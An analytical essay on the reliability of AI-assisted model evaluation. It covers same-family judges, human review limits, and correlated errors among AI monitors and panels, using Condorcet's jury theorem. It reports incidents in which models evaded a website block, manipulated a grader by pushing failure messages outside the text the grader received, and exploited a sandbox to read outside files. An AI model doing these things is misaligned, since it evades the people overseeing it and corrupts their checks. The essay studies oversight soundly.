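Anthropic faced this problem when its staff, under time pressure, had Claude Opus 4.6 debug its own evaluation infrastructure and analyse the results. The company's *System Card* (2026) for that model calls this a structural challenge, because Anthropic's evaluations rely more and more on its models. It also warns that, with better models and tight schedules, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It says the company was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but doesn't describe the mitigations.

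Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have interfered, given its training methods and the lack of any evidence that the model had dangerous goals.

Critics replied that the second reason is circular. Anthropic would also have found no evidence of tampering if Opus 4.6 had successfully tampered with the tests, so finding none can't rule it out. This objection seems right for any evidence that depended on code the model had repaired or results it had analysed. Anthropic's short disclosure doesn't list the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence that includes. The UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups also tested the model, so some of the evidence presumably didn't depend on the model's work.

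The first reason holds up better because it concerns the training method and would apply even if nobody had evaluated Opus 4.6. But confidence in the method comes largely from the good behaviour of earlier models, which people also established through evaluations. If those evaluations used less AI help, as Anthropic's remark about growing reliance suggests, the circularity is weaker and less direct, but it remains.

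Some of the results provide a reason that Anthropic didn't give in that passage. A model trying to hide dangerous abilities would aim for low scores on the tests for them, and Opus 4.6 got high ones. It scored about 100% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. It also did so well on automated tests of AI research that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out its next level of risk. The company instead relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. The high scores make it unlikely that anyone, human or AI, had rigged these tests to make the model look harmless. This reasoning doesn't apply to the tests of the model's goals, which the second reason depends on, because those results were reassuring.

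Both of Anthropic's reasons also concern only deliberate interference. A model with good goals can still misread a scoring rule, as in the leap-year example, and a hurried engineer can still accept the change.

### Evaluators from the same family

Later system cards describe how Claude models are used throughout the assessment of new Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports that researchers sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. Tools running on its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts. In a separate audit, an "investigator" model probed the new model in 2,600 simulated sessions, and a "judge" model scored its behaviour on several dozen dimensions.

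Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review the draft of the alignment section, which reports on misaligned behaviour. The model had access to many of the company's internal discussions, so it could compare what staff were saying with what they planned to publish. Its review described the draft as broadly accurate but criticised, among other things, the lack of an evaluation specifically for "training-gaming" (roughly, behaving in whatever way training rewards, for the sake of the reward). Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

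But unless staff told Mythos Preview to avoid old reviews, it found its own review of the equivalent section for Opus 4.7 and wrote a very similar one, so the second review wasn't independent of the first. The instruction stopped this repetition, though it couldn't remove any similarities that came from the same model writing both.

In June 2026, critics of the Opus 4.8 assessment pointed out that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from the same training pipeline and tend to reason alike. When one approves of the other's behaviour, the agreement may show that the model family is consistent without showing much about whether the behaviour is good. The critics accepted that Anthropic had acknowledged possible bias in its judges, but thought its main check for this was too narrow. That check compares the marks a judge gives a text when told that Claude wrote it with the marks it gives otherwise.

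This complaint is justified. Such a test measures favouritism, and a model can judge related models fairly while still missing everything they miss. Favouritism also occurs. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 marked transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first Anthropic model to do so since Opus 4.7.

Still, same-family evaluators often do report problems, so the whole arrangement is not comparable to Roxanne's gauge. The review by Opus 4.7 found that in about one in a thousand training episodes, Opus 4.8 tried to guess what would please a grader, even where this differed from the task's purpose. Anthropic called the wider trend the most concerning one in the model's training. The automated audit of Mythos 5.1 rated it slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5. These evaluators can clearly detect some faults in models from their own family,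 but it is unclear how many others they don't recognise as faults.

An incident with Opus 4.8 shows what such a fault might look like. During evaluations, the model occasionally tried to get around a block on certain websites. In one case it acknowledged in its reasoning that this was "getting into evasion territory", but went ahead, arguing that the task was legitimate and the block was probably a misconfiguration. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the behaviour. A judge with the same habits of reasoning might have accepted this excuse and left the behaviour unreported.

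In another incident, Opus 4.8 actively tried to influence a grader, a language model that checked whether it had finished a task. The grader received only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript, and it kept rejecting the work because some software tests were failing. Opus 4.8 decided that the grader was wrong, planned to stop writing the word "failed", and set out to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of those 400 kilobytes. Anthropic described such attempts as very rare. The incident shows that a model can work out what text an automated grader receives and act on that knowledge, even without a hidden long-term plan. It isn't evidence that Opus 4.8 tampered with its safety evaluation, because this grader was used to keep the model working.

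An outside institution may still use an evaluator from the same family as the models it tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, ran the simulations for all four, playing the users and inventing the results of the tools the models called. The researchers chose it because it had done best as an evaluator in early trials, which is a good reason. A weaker evaluator from another company might have made different mistakes but caught fewer problems. Whether switching would be worthwhile depends on how much the models' errors overlap, which researchers can measure.

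### What human readers can catch

The usual reply to worries about AI judges is that people read some of the transcripts themselves. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic's experts read hundreds or thousands of the tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts that the targeted evaluations produced. For Mythos 5.1, they read hundreds, alongside extensive model-assisted review.

How much human review helps depends on which transcripts people read. Souly and colleagues used an AI grader, which flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People then reviewed a subset of the flagged runs and judged every one a false alarm, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for doing something less than ideal. Without this review, the institute might have accused several models of sabotage based only on the grader's flags. But people who read only flagged runs can't discover sabotage that the grader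 missed. Souly and colleagues also had difficulty tuning the grader because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on.

To find out what a judge misses, people have to read transcripts it has passed, preferably chosen at random and before they see its verdict. Reading a few hundred can reveal a common blind spot, including a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to ask the judge about. Rare behaviour is much harder to find this way. If something happens in 0.1% of transcripts, like the speculation about graders, someone who reads 1,000 at random has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. If it happens in 0.01%, the chance is about 10%. The attempts to get around the website block made up less than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, so human readers would probably never have found them without an AI to search for them. Removing AI from the process altogether would mean losing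 findings like this one.

Human readers are also limited because they see only what the model did in the test. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught. Its test transcripts would contain no sabotage, so even an expert who read all of them carefully would find nothing wrong.

This worry is more than theoretical if models can tell when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. During the automated audit, an AI investigator examined the model's internal states and an AI judge scored the findings. In 43% of the transcripts, the score was high enough to mean that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. If the judge is from the same model family,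 this is also an example of a same-family evaluation producing an unfavourable result, and one that no reader could have found from the text alone. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that information, it's hard to say how far to trust a clean transcript.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, applied much the same test to a whole document. After reading a 120-page system card, nostalgebraist asked whether a model that people ought to worry about might have a very similar card. nostalgebraist still somewhat trusted Anthropic's decision to release the model, partly because of experience with the released model and partly because the company seemed to have further evidence that it hadn't published. Ordinary use adds evidence from outside the tests. The unpublished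 evidence may also be good, but readers have to take the company's word for it.

In the September card, Anthropic acknowledged that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, had caught several recent incidents. In one, a partner testing Fable 5.1 noticed that the model had exploited a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) to read files outside. On further investigation, the partner found that the older Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Same-family judges were not necessarily to blame, because Anthropic also admitted that its audit had thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, and a judge can't report behaviour that the tests don't bring out.

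## What happens to a panel when its members share one AI adviser

Institutions ask for second opinions in the hope of catching problems they overlooked, as when an outside partner noticed a sandbox exploit that Anthropic's own tests had missed. They often convene a panel, such as the reviewers of a scientific paper or a committee that advises on releasing a model, so that the majority can outvote a member who makes a mistake. But if all the members consult the same AI system, most of them may make the same mistake and outvote the one who got it right.

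### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 why a majority can be more reliable than the people in it. His jury theorem concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It requires each judge to be competent, meaning more than 50% likely to be right (in the simplest version, all are equally competent), and the judges to be statistically independent. If both conditions hold, the probability that a majority vote is right rises with the size of the panel and approaches certainty.

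Take three judges who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 14.7%, which adds 44.1%. So the majority is right 78.4% of the time. For any odd number n of judges with accuracy p, the same reasoning gives:

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed from h = (n + 1)/2 to h = n

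Here h is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h judges out of n. Nine judges who are each right 70% of the time have a correct majority 90.1% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is wrong in fewer than one case in 50,000. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculates that 10,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time have a 98% chance of a correct majority.

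Multiplying the judges' probabilities, as the formula does, is valid only if the judges are independent. If two judges each have a 0.7 chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7 only if one being right doesn't change the chance that the other is.

### Nine judges and one adviser

Now give the nine judges an AI adviser that is right 90% of the time. On each case, each judge follows it with probability one half and otherwise decides alone, with her usual 70% accuracy. (The statistician Philip Boland and his colleagues studied this kind of model in 1989, with a human "opinion leader" instead of an AI.)

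When the adviser is right, a judge is right 85% of the time, because she either follows it or has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer alone. When it is wrong, she is right only 35% of the time, because she has to ignore it and judge correctly herself. Overall she is right in 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80% of cases, so the adviser makes each panel member ten percentage points more accurate.

The shared adviser has barely improved the panel's accuracy, raising it from 90.1% to 91.2%. That 91.2% is an average, since the majority of nine is right 99.4% of the time when the adviser is right and 17.2% of the time when it is wrong. The majority of nine independent judges with 80% accuracy would have been right 98.0% of the time. Somebody who knew only the judges' individual records might therefore expect the panel to be wrong in 2% of cases, when it is wrong in almost 9%. This mistake is an example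 of correlation neglect, treating overlapping evidence as if it came from separate sources.

The results for other rates of following are:

| How often each judge follows the adviser | One judge is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 90.1% | over 99.99% |
| 20% of the time | 74% | 92.7% | 98.9% |
| 50% of the time | 80% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Always | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

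The nine-person panel is more accurate when its members follow the adviser a fifth of the time than half the time, even though each member alone is less accurate. So an institution that tested its reviewers one at a time could adopt a tool that improved all of them but made their joint decisions less accurate. For the panel of 101, even light use of the adviser does some harm, and heavy use raises the panel's error rate from almost zero to 10%.

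Unanimity also becomes less reassuring. Nine unassisted judges are all wrong about once in 50,000 cases, but nine who follow the adviser half the time are all wrong about once in 500. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, make the same point about panels of AI models, where a user can't tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one.

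### How much following is too much

A large panel inherits the adviser's errors if most of its members are wrong whenever the adviser is. Call the probability of following f. When the adviser is wrong, a judge is right with probability (1 − f) × p, since she has to decide alone and decide correctly. The majority of a large panel goes wrong if this is below one half, which happens when

f > 1 − 1/(2p)

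The threshold is about 29% for judges who are right 70% of the time, 17% for judges at 60% and 44% for judges at 90%. Better judges can therefore follow the adviser more before the panel stops correcting its errors. A more accurate adviser makes fewer errors for the panel to adopt, but the threshold stays the same because the adviser's accuracy isn't part of the formula.

Boland's opinion leader was exactly as accurate as the voters. Spiekermann and Goodin's *Courts of many minds* (2012) examined the influence of opinion leaders while assessing arguments that courts should defer to the views of many people. According to Karge's *Bridging Dependence* (2026), Spiekermann and Goodin allowed the leader's accuracy to differ from the voters' and identified the threshold at which Condorcet's result breaks down.

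Karge's contribution is to translate the opinion-leader model into standard statistical measures. If the adviser's accuracy is a, the covariance between any two judges' votes is f² × a × (1 − a), or 0.0225 in the example with half following. Hiring better judges would raise the threshold but leave the covariance unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the judges' own accuracy. The correlation does depend on it, and is 0.14 in the same example. If the adviser and the judges are equally accurate, the correlation is f².

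At the 29% threshold, the correlation between two judges is only about 0.04. A researcher who found that figure in a study of reviewers might well report that they were close to independent, which would be a fair description for a panel of three. But in a very large panel, a correlation this small can determine whether the panel corrects all the adviser's mistakes or none of them.

Krishna Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) sets a limit on how much correlation between votes a majority can tolerate, without assuming a particular cause such as an opinion leader. The limit applies to the average correlation across all pairs of voters, so a panel can include a few members who think alike, provided most pairs don't. If two of nine reviewers use the same chatbot, only one of the 36 pairs is affected. If all nine use it, every pair is affected, and adding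 more reviewers who use it doesn't lower the average correlation.

### Why a panel is only as good as its evidence

The comparison so far overstates how reliable the unassisted panel would be. Its 101 members could come very close to certainty only if they had nothing in common that might mislead them. Members of real panels usually do have such things in common, since they read the same transcripts and probably had similar training.

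Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, describe a case much like that of the two doctors with the same faulty textbook. A team of doctors has to say whether a woman is pregnant, and the test gives a rare false negative. Most of them will be wrong, and asking more doctors won't help, because they would all be relying on the same test result.

Treating such cases separately doesn't save Condorcet's theorem. Once we hold the test result fixed, the doctors' errors are independent again, because knowing that one doctor erred doesn't help us predict whether another did. But the theorem also requires competence, meaning that each doctor is right more than half the time. That may be true in general, but it isn't true when the test is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), also by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls this a fundamental tension, because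 independence is plausible only if we hold many of the shared circumstances fixed, while competence is plausible only if we average over them.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution drops the claim that a panel's accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. In the simplest version, each judge has the same probability, above one half, of being right on easy problems and wrong on hard ones. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. A large panel therefore converges on what its shared evidence supports, which is the truth only when that evidence isn't misleading.

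The 101 assisted judges fit this description. For them, a problem is easy when the adviser is right and hard when the adviser is wrong, so their accuracy settles at 90%. If the transcripts they all read are also misleading in some cases, that limit will be lower.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a related theorem under which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. It doesn't apply to the assisted judges, because it requires a judge's chance of being right to be above 50% by any given margin at least as often as it is below 50% by the same margin. The assisted judges have an 85% chance of being right when the adviser is right and a 35% chance when it is wrong, so they are sometimes 15 points below 50% but never exactly 15 points above. Their panel does best with about eleven members and gets slightly worse beyond that, because a small panel sometimes overrules a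 wrong adviser by luck, which a large panel almost never does.

However, an AI adviser could help a panel in the same way that discussion does. When members discuss a question, they share their sources, which makes their opinions more alike but usually also better informed. If the adviser points out a passage in the transcripts that all nine evaluators had overlooked, and they read it and judge it for themselves, a hard problem may become an easy one. The calculation assumes that judges copy the adviser's verdict, so it has little bearing on an adviser that only directs them to evidence. Such an adviser can still mislead the whole panel by leaving out the same passage.

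### Followers who know when to disagree

Estlund argues that judges can defer a good deal to a shared opinion leader without violating the independence condition of Condorcet's theorem. The condition requires only that one judge's chance of being right is independent of whether another is right, not that their votes are unrelated.

In his first example, a leader is right 80% of the time. Two voters are each right 60% of the time and agree with the leader 60% of the time. Yet they are both right in exactly 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), as they would be if their votes were independent. If each had been right only 55% of the time before starting to defer, deferring would have made them more accurate without making their votes less independent.

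When the leader is right, these voters tend to make their errors on different cases from each other. Estlund recognises that this would be strange in real life and offers a second example meant to avoid any such pattern, but it still contains one. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, so without a pattern they would both be right in 25% of those cases. In Estlund's example, they are both right in 23.75%.

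The gap is tiny, but the example depends on it. If two people consult the same adviser separately, and each is more likely to be right when the adviser is, then whether one is right is positively correlated with whether the other is. So Estlund shows that deference and independence are logically compatible, but not that nine reviewers who each open the same chatbot could have both.

His more useful idea is that followers can "add some wisdom" to the leader's. He imagines a reader who votes with the *New York Times* editorials seven times out of ten. If the reader picks the seven at random, he calls it blind deference. But some readers can detect the newspaper's blind spots, or the commercial pressures on its opinions, and tend to disagree when it is wrong.

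Estlund's test for whether followers add enough wisdom is whether they are right at least as often as they agree with the leader. In the running example, judges follow the adviser half the time and otherwise often reach the same answer on their own, so they agree with it 83% of the time. They are right 80% of the time, so they narrowly fail the test.

This test is the 29% threshold in another form. When the adviser is right, a judge is right exactly when she agrees with it. She can therefore be right more often than she agrees only if, when the adviser is wrong, she is right more often than not. Estlund offers the test as a condition for independence, but it is better used to identify when a large panel of judges deciding separately will overrule its adviser's mistakes.

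This also means that how often the judges follow the adviser overall matters less than it seemed to. Suppose they follow it half the time when it is right but only a fifth of the time when it is wrong, perhaps because its wrong answers tend to look slightly off. They then follow it 47% of the time, well above the threshold for blind deference. But when the adviser errs, each judge is right 56% of the time (0.8 × 70%), so a large enough panel will correct it.

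The experiment by Shi and colleagues isn't encouraging about whether overseers can do this. On the questions that the model Sonnet got wrong, their committees were right well under half the time without its suggestions, and even less often with them. The 50% threshold strictly applies only to questions with two possible answers, though, and specialists may be much better than crowd workers at spotting a bad answer. Still, the result suggests that the running example is optimistic in assuming that judges who ignore the adviser keep their 70% accuracy on the cases it gets wrong, since those cases may be hard for people too.

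### Whether followers add evidence

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem. If two experts disagree and one has many more supporters, should a layperson count that support in that expert's favour?

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, argued that whether more supporters make a claim more credible depends on how they came to agree. He imagined a guru whose followers accept whatever he believes. Such a follower is a "non-discriminating reflector", who would share the guru's belief whether it was true or false. Once we know what the guru thinks, the agreement of one follower, or of a thousand, gives us no further evidence that he is right.

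The rule for updating odds after a circular check applies here too. The guru's followers are certain to agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so their agreement does not change the odds that he is right.

In the running example, a judge who uses the adviser adds less evidence by agreeing with it than an unassisted judge does. If both answers were equally likely at the start, the adviser's verdict alone gives odds of 9 to 1 (90%) that it is right. If an unassisted judge then reaches the same verdict, the odds rise to 21 to 1 (95.5%), because she would agree 70% of the time if the adviser were right and 30% if it were wrong. A judge who follows the adviser half the time, and otherwise judges for herself, would agree 85% of the time if it were right and 65% if it were wrong, so her agreement raises the odds only to about 12 to 1 (92.2%). It takes about three such judges to add as much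 evidence as one unassisted judge.

Large assisted panels therefore contain much more information than their majority votes reveal. Of 101 judges who follow the adviser half the time, about 15 will disagree with it when it is right and about 35 when it is wrong. A chairman who knew these rates could overrule the adviser whenever 27 or more judges dissented, and he would be right more than 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the majority. A vote of 65 to 36 in favor of the adviser's answer would be strong evidence that the answer is wrong. Real chairmen don't know the rates this precisely, but they can find out what the adviser recommended and notice when unusually many judges reject it.

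David Coady replied to Goldman in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that even an uncritical follower can provide evidence, because she may have used good judgment in choosing whom to follow. If a doctor who is a good judge of cardiologists accepts everything a certain cardiologist says, her loyalty is some evidence that the cardiologist is good. This is a good point when people really choose. If nine evaluators had each tried several AI tools and settled on the same one, that would be a reason to think well of the tool. But if the evaluators use it because their institute bought one licence for everybody, their use shows only what the institute bought. Even a well-informed choice is evidence only of how reliable the tool is in general, and can't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

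Jennifer Lackey's *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) defends followers more broadly. It distinguishes blind reliance from "autonomous dependence", in which someone takes a belief from another person but has reasons to think the source reliable, watches for signs that the belief is wrong, and takes responsibility for holding it. Such a person would have rejected the belief if something had been wrong with it, so her acceptance carries some weight even though she did no research of her own. Lackey thinks most people who depend on others for beliefs are like this, and that someone who merely repeated another person's beliefs would hardly count as an expert.

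Lackey's and Goldman's views are closer than they seem. A follower who would notice a mistake is less likely to agree when there is one, so her agreement adds evidence by Goldman's own test. It is harder to say how much evidence nine such followers add on a panel, because that depends on whether they would notice the same mistakes.

Suppose that the adviser is wrong in 10% of cases, that half of its mistakes are obvious to any attentive reader, and that nobody on the panel can detect the other half. Suppose also that nobody rejects a correct answer. When the first judge accepts the adviser's answer, she rules out an obvious mistake, and the probability that the answer is right rises from 90% to 94.7%. Acceptance by the second judge, or by all of the next eight, does not raise this probability further, even if they all read carefully and would have reported any mistake they saw.

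Suppose instead that each judge independently has a 50% chance of noticing any given mistake. The first acceptance again raises the probability to 94.7%, but the second raises it to 97.3%, and the ninth to about 99.98%. These judges are as vigilant as before and depend on the adviser just as much. An evaluator who catches wrong dates and another who knows what sabotage looks like in code might come close to this independence, but nine people who all check whether the summary reads sensibly would not.

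## Whether consulting several AI models restores independence

The obvious remedy for a panel that shares one AI adviser is to give its members different advisers. An evaluator working alone can do much the same by running her transcripts through models from two or three companies and rereading the passages they disagree about. She would then catch a mistake that only one model makes but not one that they all make, and models from rival companies often make the same mistakes.

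### Why rival models go wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement would be expected even if the models were independent, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

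Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did models with the same architecture, but in the largest dataset each shared trait added only about seven or eight percentage points to the agreement. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their companies and architectures differed.

One likely cause is that most companies train their models on much of the same public internet text, so a popular misconception can reach all of them. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found biases about the world's writing systems in models from four companies and attributes them to this shared text. The companies also use similar methods. Most use the same basic architecture, the transformer, and then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, which may reward the same habits in every model.

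*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests all these causes to explain why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini tended to err in the same direction when forecasting 568 events, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. (Those figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Two forecasters who answered "50%" every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome alone would decide the direction of each error.)

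Companies also train models on text that other models wrote, and *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) lists this as one reason that models are converging. One company's model could therefore pick up a mistake from another's, even if few people had ever made that mistake. Outsiders usually can't tell whether this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, but the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

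### Nine judges with about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a varied panel of AI judges is worth. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

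The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they err on exactly the same items. To turn this into an effective number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, in which k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The formula compares variances. Averaging k independent judges divides the variance of one judge's error by k, but correlation makes the result 1 + (k − 1)φ times larger. The average of these nine judges therefore varies as much as the average of about two independent ones. Five judges already provide almost two independent votes, and adding more of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1/φ, which here is about 2.6.

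The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. Kohli simulated independent votes from the same judges, keeping each one's pattern of errors on easy, medium and hard items, and the simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the real panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Cleverer ways of combining the votes didn't reliably recover more than 11% of the shortfall, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

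All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. However, 36 of the 51 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had given the same wrong answer as the panel. Many of these items may be ambiguous. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for the five items in the third where people disagreed least.

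Kohli also estimated an effective number for people, by drawing ten human labels for each item, and got 5.8 on the main dataset and 4.0 and 4.8 on the other two. This suggests that people's errors overlap much less than the models'. But the comparison favours people, because the right answer was whatever most of them chose. If most of them had shared a misconception, Kohli would have counted it as correct and marked any model that avoided it as wrong.

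Judging pairs of sentences is also very different from evaluating a frontier model, and newer models have replaced the ones Kohli tested. But the result doesn't depend entirely on human majorities. When the judges had to pick the better of two answers to a prompt, on items with fixed correct choices, they provided 1.99 effective votes.

### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number of judges depends only on how often pairs of them err together. An overseer usually cares more about how often all of them err together, and this can differ between panels with the same effective number.

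Suppose dangerous cases come in four equally common kinds, and each of three monitors misses two kinds. In one arrangement, all three monitors miss the first kind, and each of the other kinds gets past just one monitor. In another, all three catch the first kind, and each of the others gets past a different pair of monitors. In both arrangements, any two monitors both miss a quarter of the cases, as they would if their errors were independent, so the formula gives three full votes. Yet a quarter of the cases get past all three monitors in the first arrangement, and none do in the second.

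Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models studied, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is only 5.2% of the problems, but about two and a half times the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. No vote among the models could have solved those 17 problems, because no model had the right answer.

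A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge.

### Whether better models are more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

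They then had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B, 51% to 41%.

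Kim and colleagues give a simpler explanation for this than favoritism toward related models: a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Hiding who wrote the answer wouldn't prevent this.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture might not prevent it. The study used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so the pattern may not persist.

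Consulting several AI models seems to restore only some independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent ones. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The 0.56 estimate is based on only about thirty errors per model, but the three leading models made many more errors on a second dataset, about safety, and the correlation there was 0.60. Their majority vote on that dataset was right 68% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

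*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) found a similar trend in a task with no right answer. The researchers asked models to pick the most important sentences in web documents and compared their choices with passages that ordinary readers had highlighted for their own purposes. When each picked 14 sentences from a typical 70-sentence document, two readers had about four in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had almost nine. After the researchers removed the effects of sentence position and length, pairs of models from 2026 agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024.

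The models all received the same instruction, while the readers brought their own interests, so this comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. Even so, if an evaluator who relies on summaries asks a rival company's model for a second one, it will probably leave out many of the same passages as the first.

### What agreement and disagreement look like to the user

Even if an overseer found advisers whose errors were independent, their answers might not look very reassuring, because they would often disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often such advisers would visibly split, with at least two on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases. But all 20 are right in only 12% of cases and exactly one is wrong in 27%, so the user sees a split in the remaining 61%.

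An overseer who took every split to mean that the tools had failed, or that nobody knew the answer, would discard a lot of good advice. But it would be sensible to trust a narrow majority a little less. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right in about 94% of cases overall, but in only 84.5% of those where they divide eight to six.

Too little disagreement can be a worse sign than too much. If Kohli's nine judges had voted independently and all the items had been equally hard, they would have been unanimous on about 30 of the 1,000 items. They were unanimous on 319, and wrong on 9% of those. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of split votes a "dissent deficit" and treat it as evidence of dependence, after accounting for easy questions and differences in the advisers' accuracy.

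All this comes from a mathematical model, and Sasahara and colleagues haven't tested how people react to split panels. Still, they seem right to recommend that a system that merges several answers into one keep a minority's warning visible if it concerns a serious risk. If only one model out of five reports sabotage in a transcript, the evaluator should still read that transcript.

### What a second model buys

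Suppose an evaluator uses AI monitors from two companies, each of which misses 10% of dangerous cases, and holds the release if either objects. If φ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a dangerous case is 0.1 × 0.1 + φ × 0.1 × 0.9. This is 1% if the misses are independent, but about 6% if the correlation is 0.56, as it was for the three leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The second monitor is still worth having because it catches about four in ten of the dangerous cases the first one misses, but it would catch nine in ten if their misses were independent.

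A weaker model can be the better addition. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. If the evaluator's second monitor missed 35% of dangerous cases but its errors were that weakly correlated with the first monitor's, only about 4.5% of dangerous cases would get past both. But if the second monitor were equally poor on safe cases, it would wrongly flag about a third of them. Weak models are also less useful in a majority vote. A panel of six leading and five small models provided 3.83 effective votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

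These correlations come from models choosing between answers, and real monitors may do better or worse. Using models from different companies doesn't reliably make their errors more independent. It helped in *SynthAVE*, where judges from the same family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more like those of a Gemma judge than those of a smaller Qwen model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found that models whose writing had less structure in common also shared somewhat fewer errors, but even the most different pairs shared more than expected by chance.

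It would be safer to test candidate monitors on cases with known answers and choose ones that fail on different cases. The evaluator should check dangerous and safe cases separately, because the same overall agreement rate between two monitors could mean that they share mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

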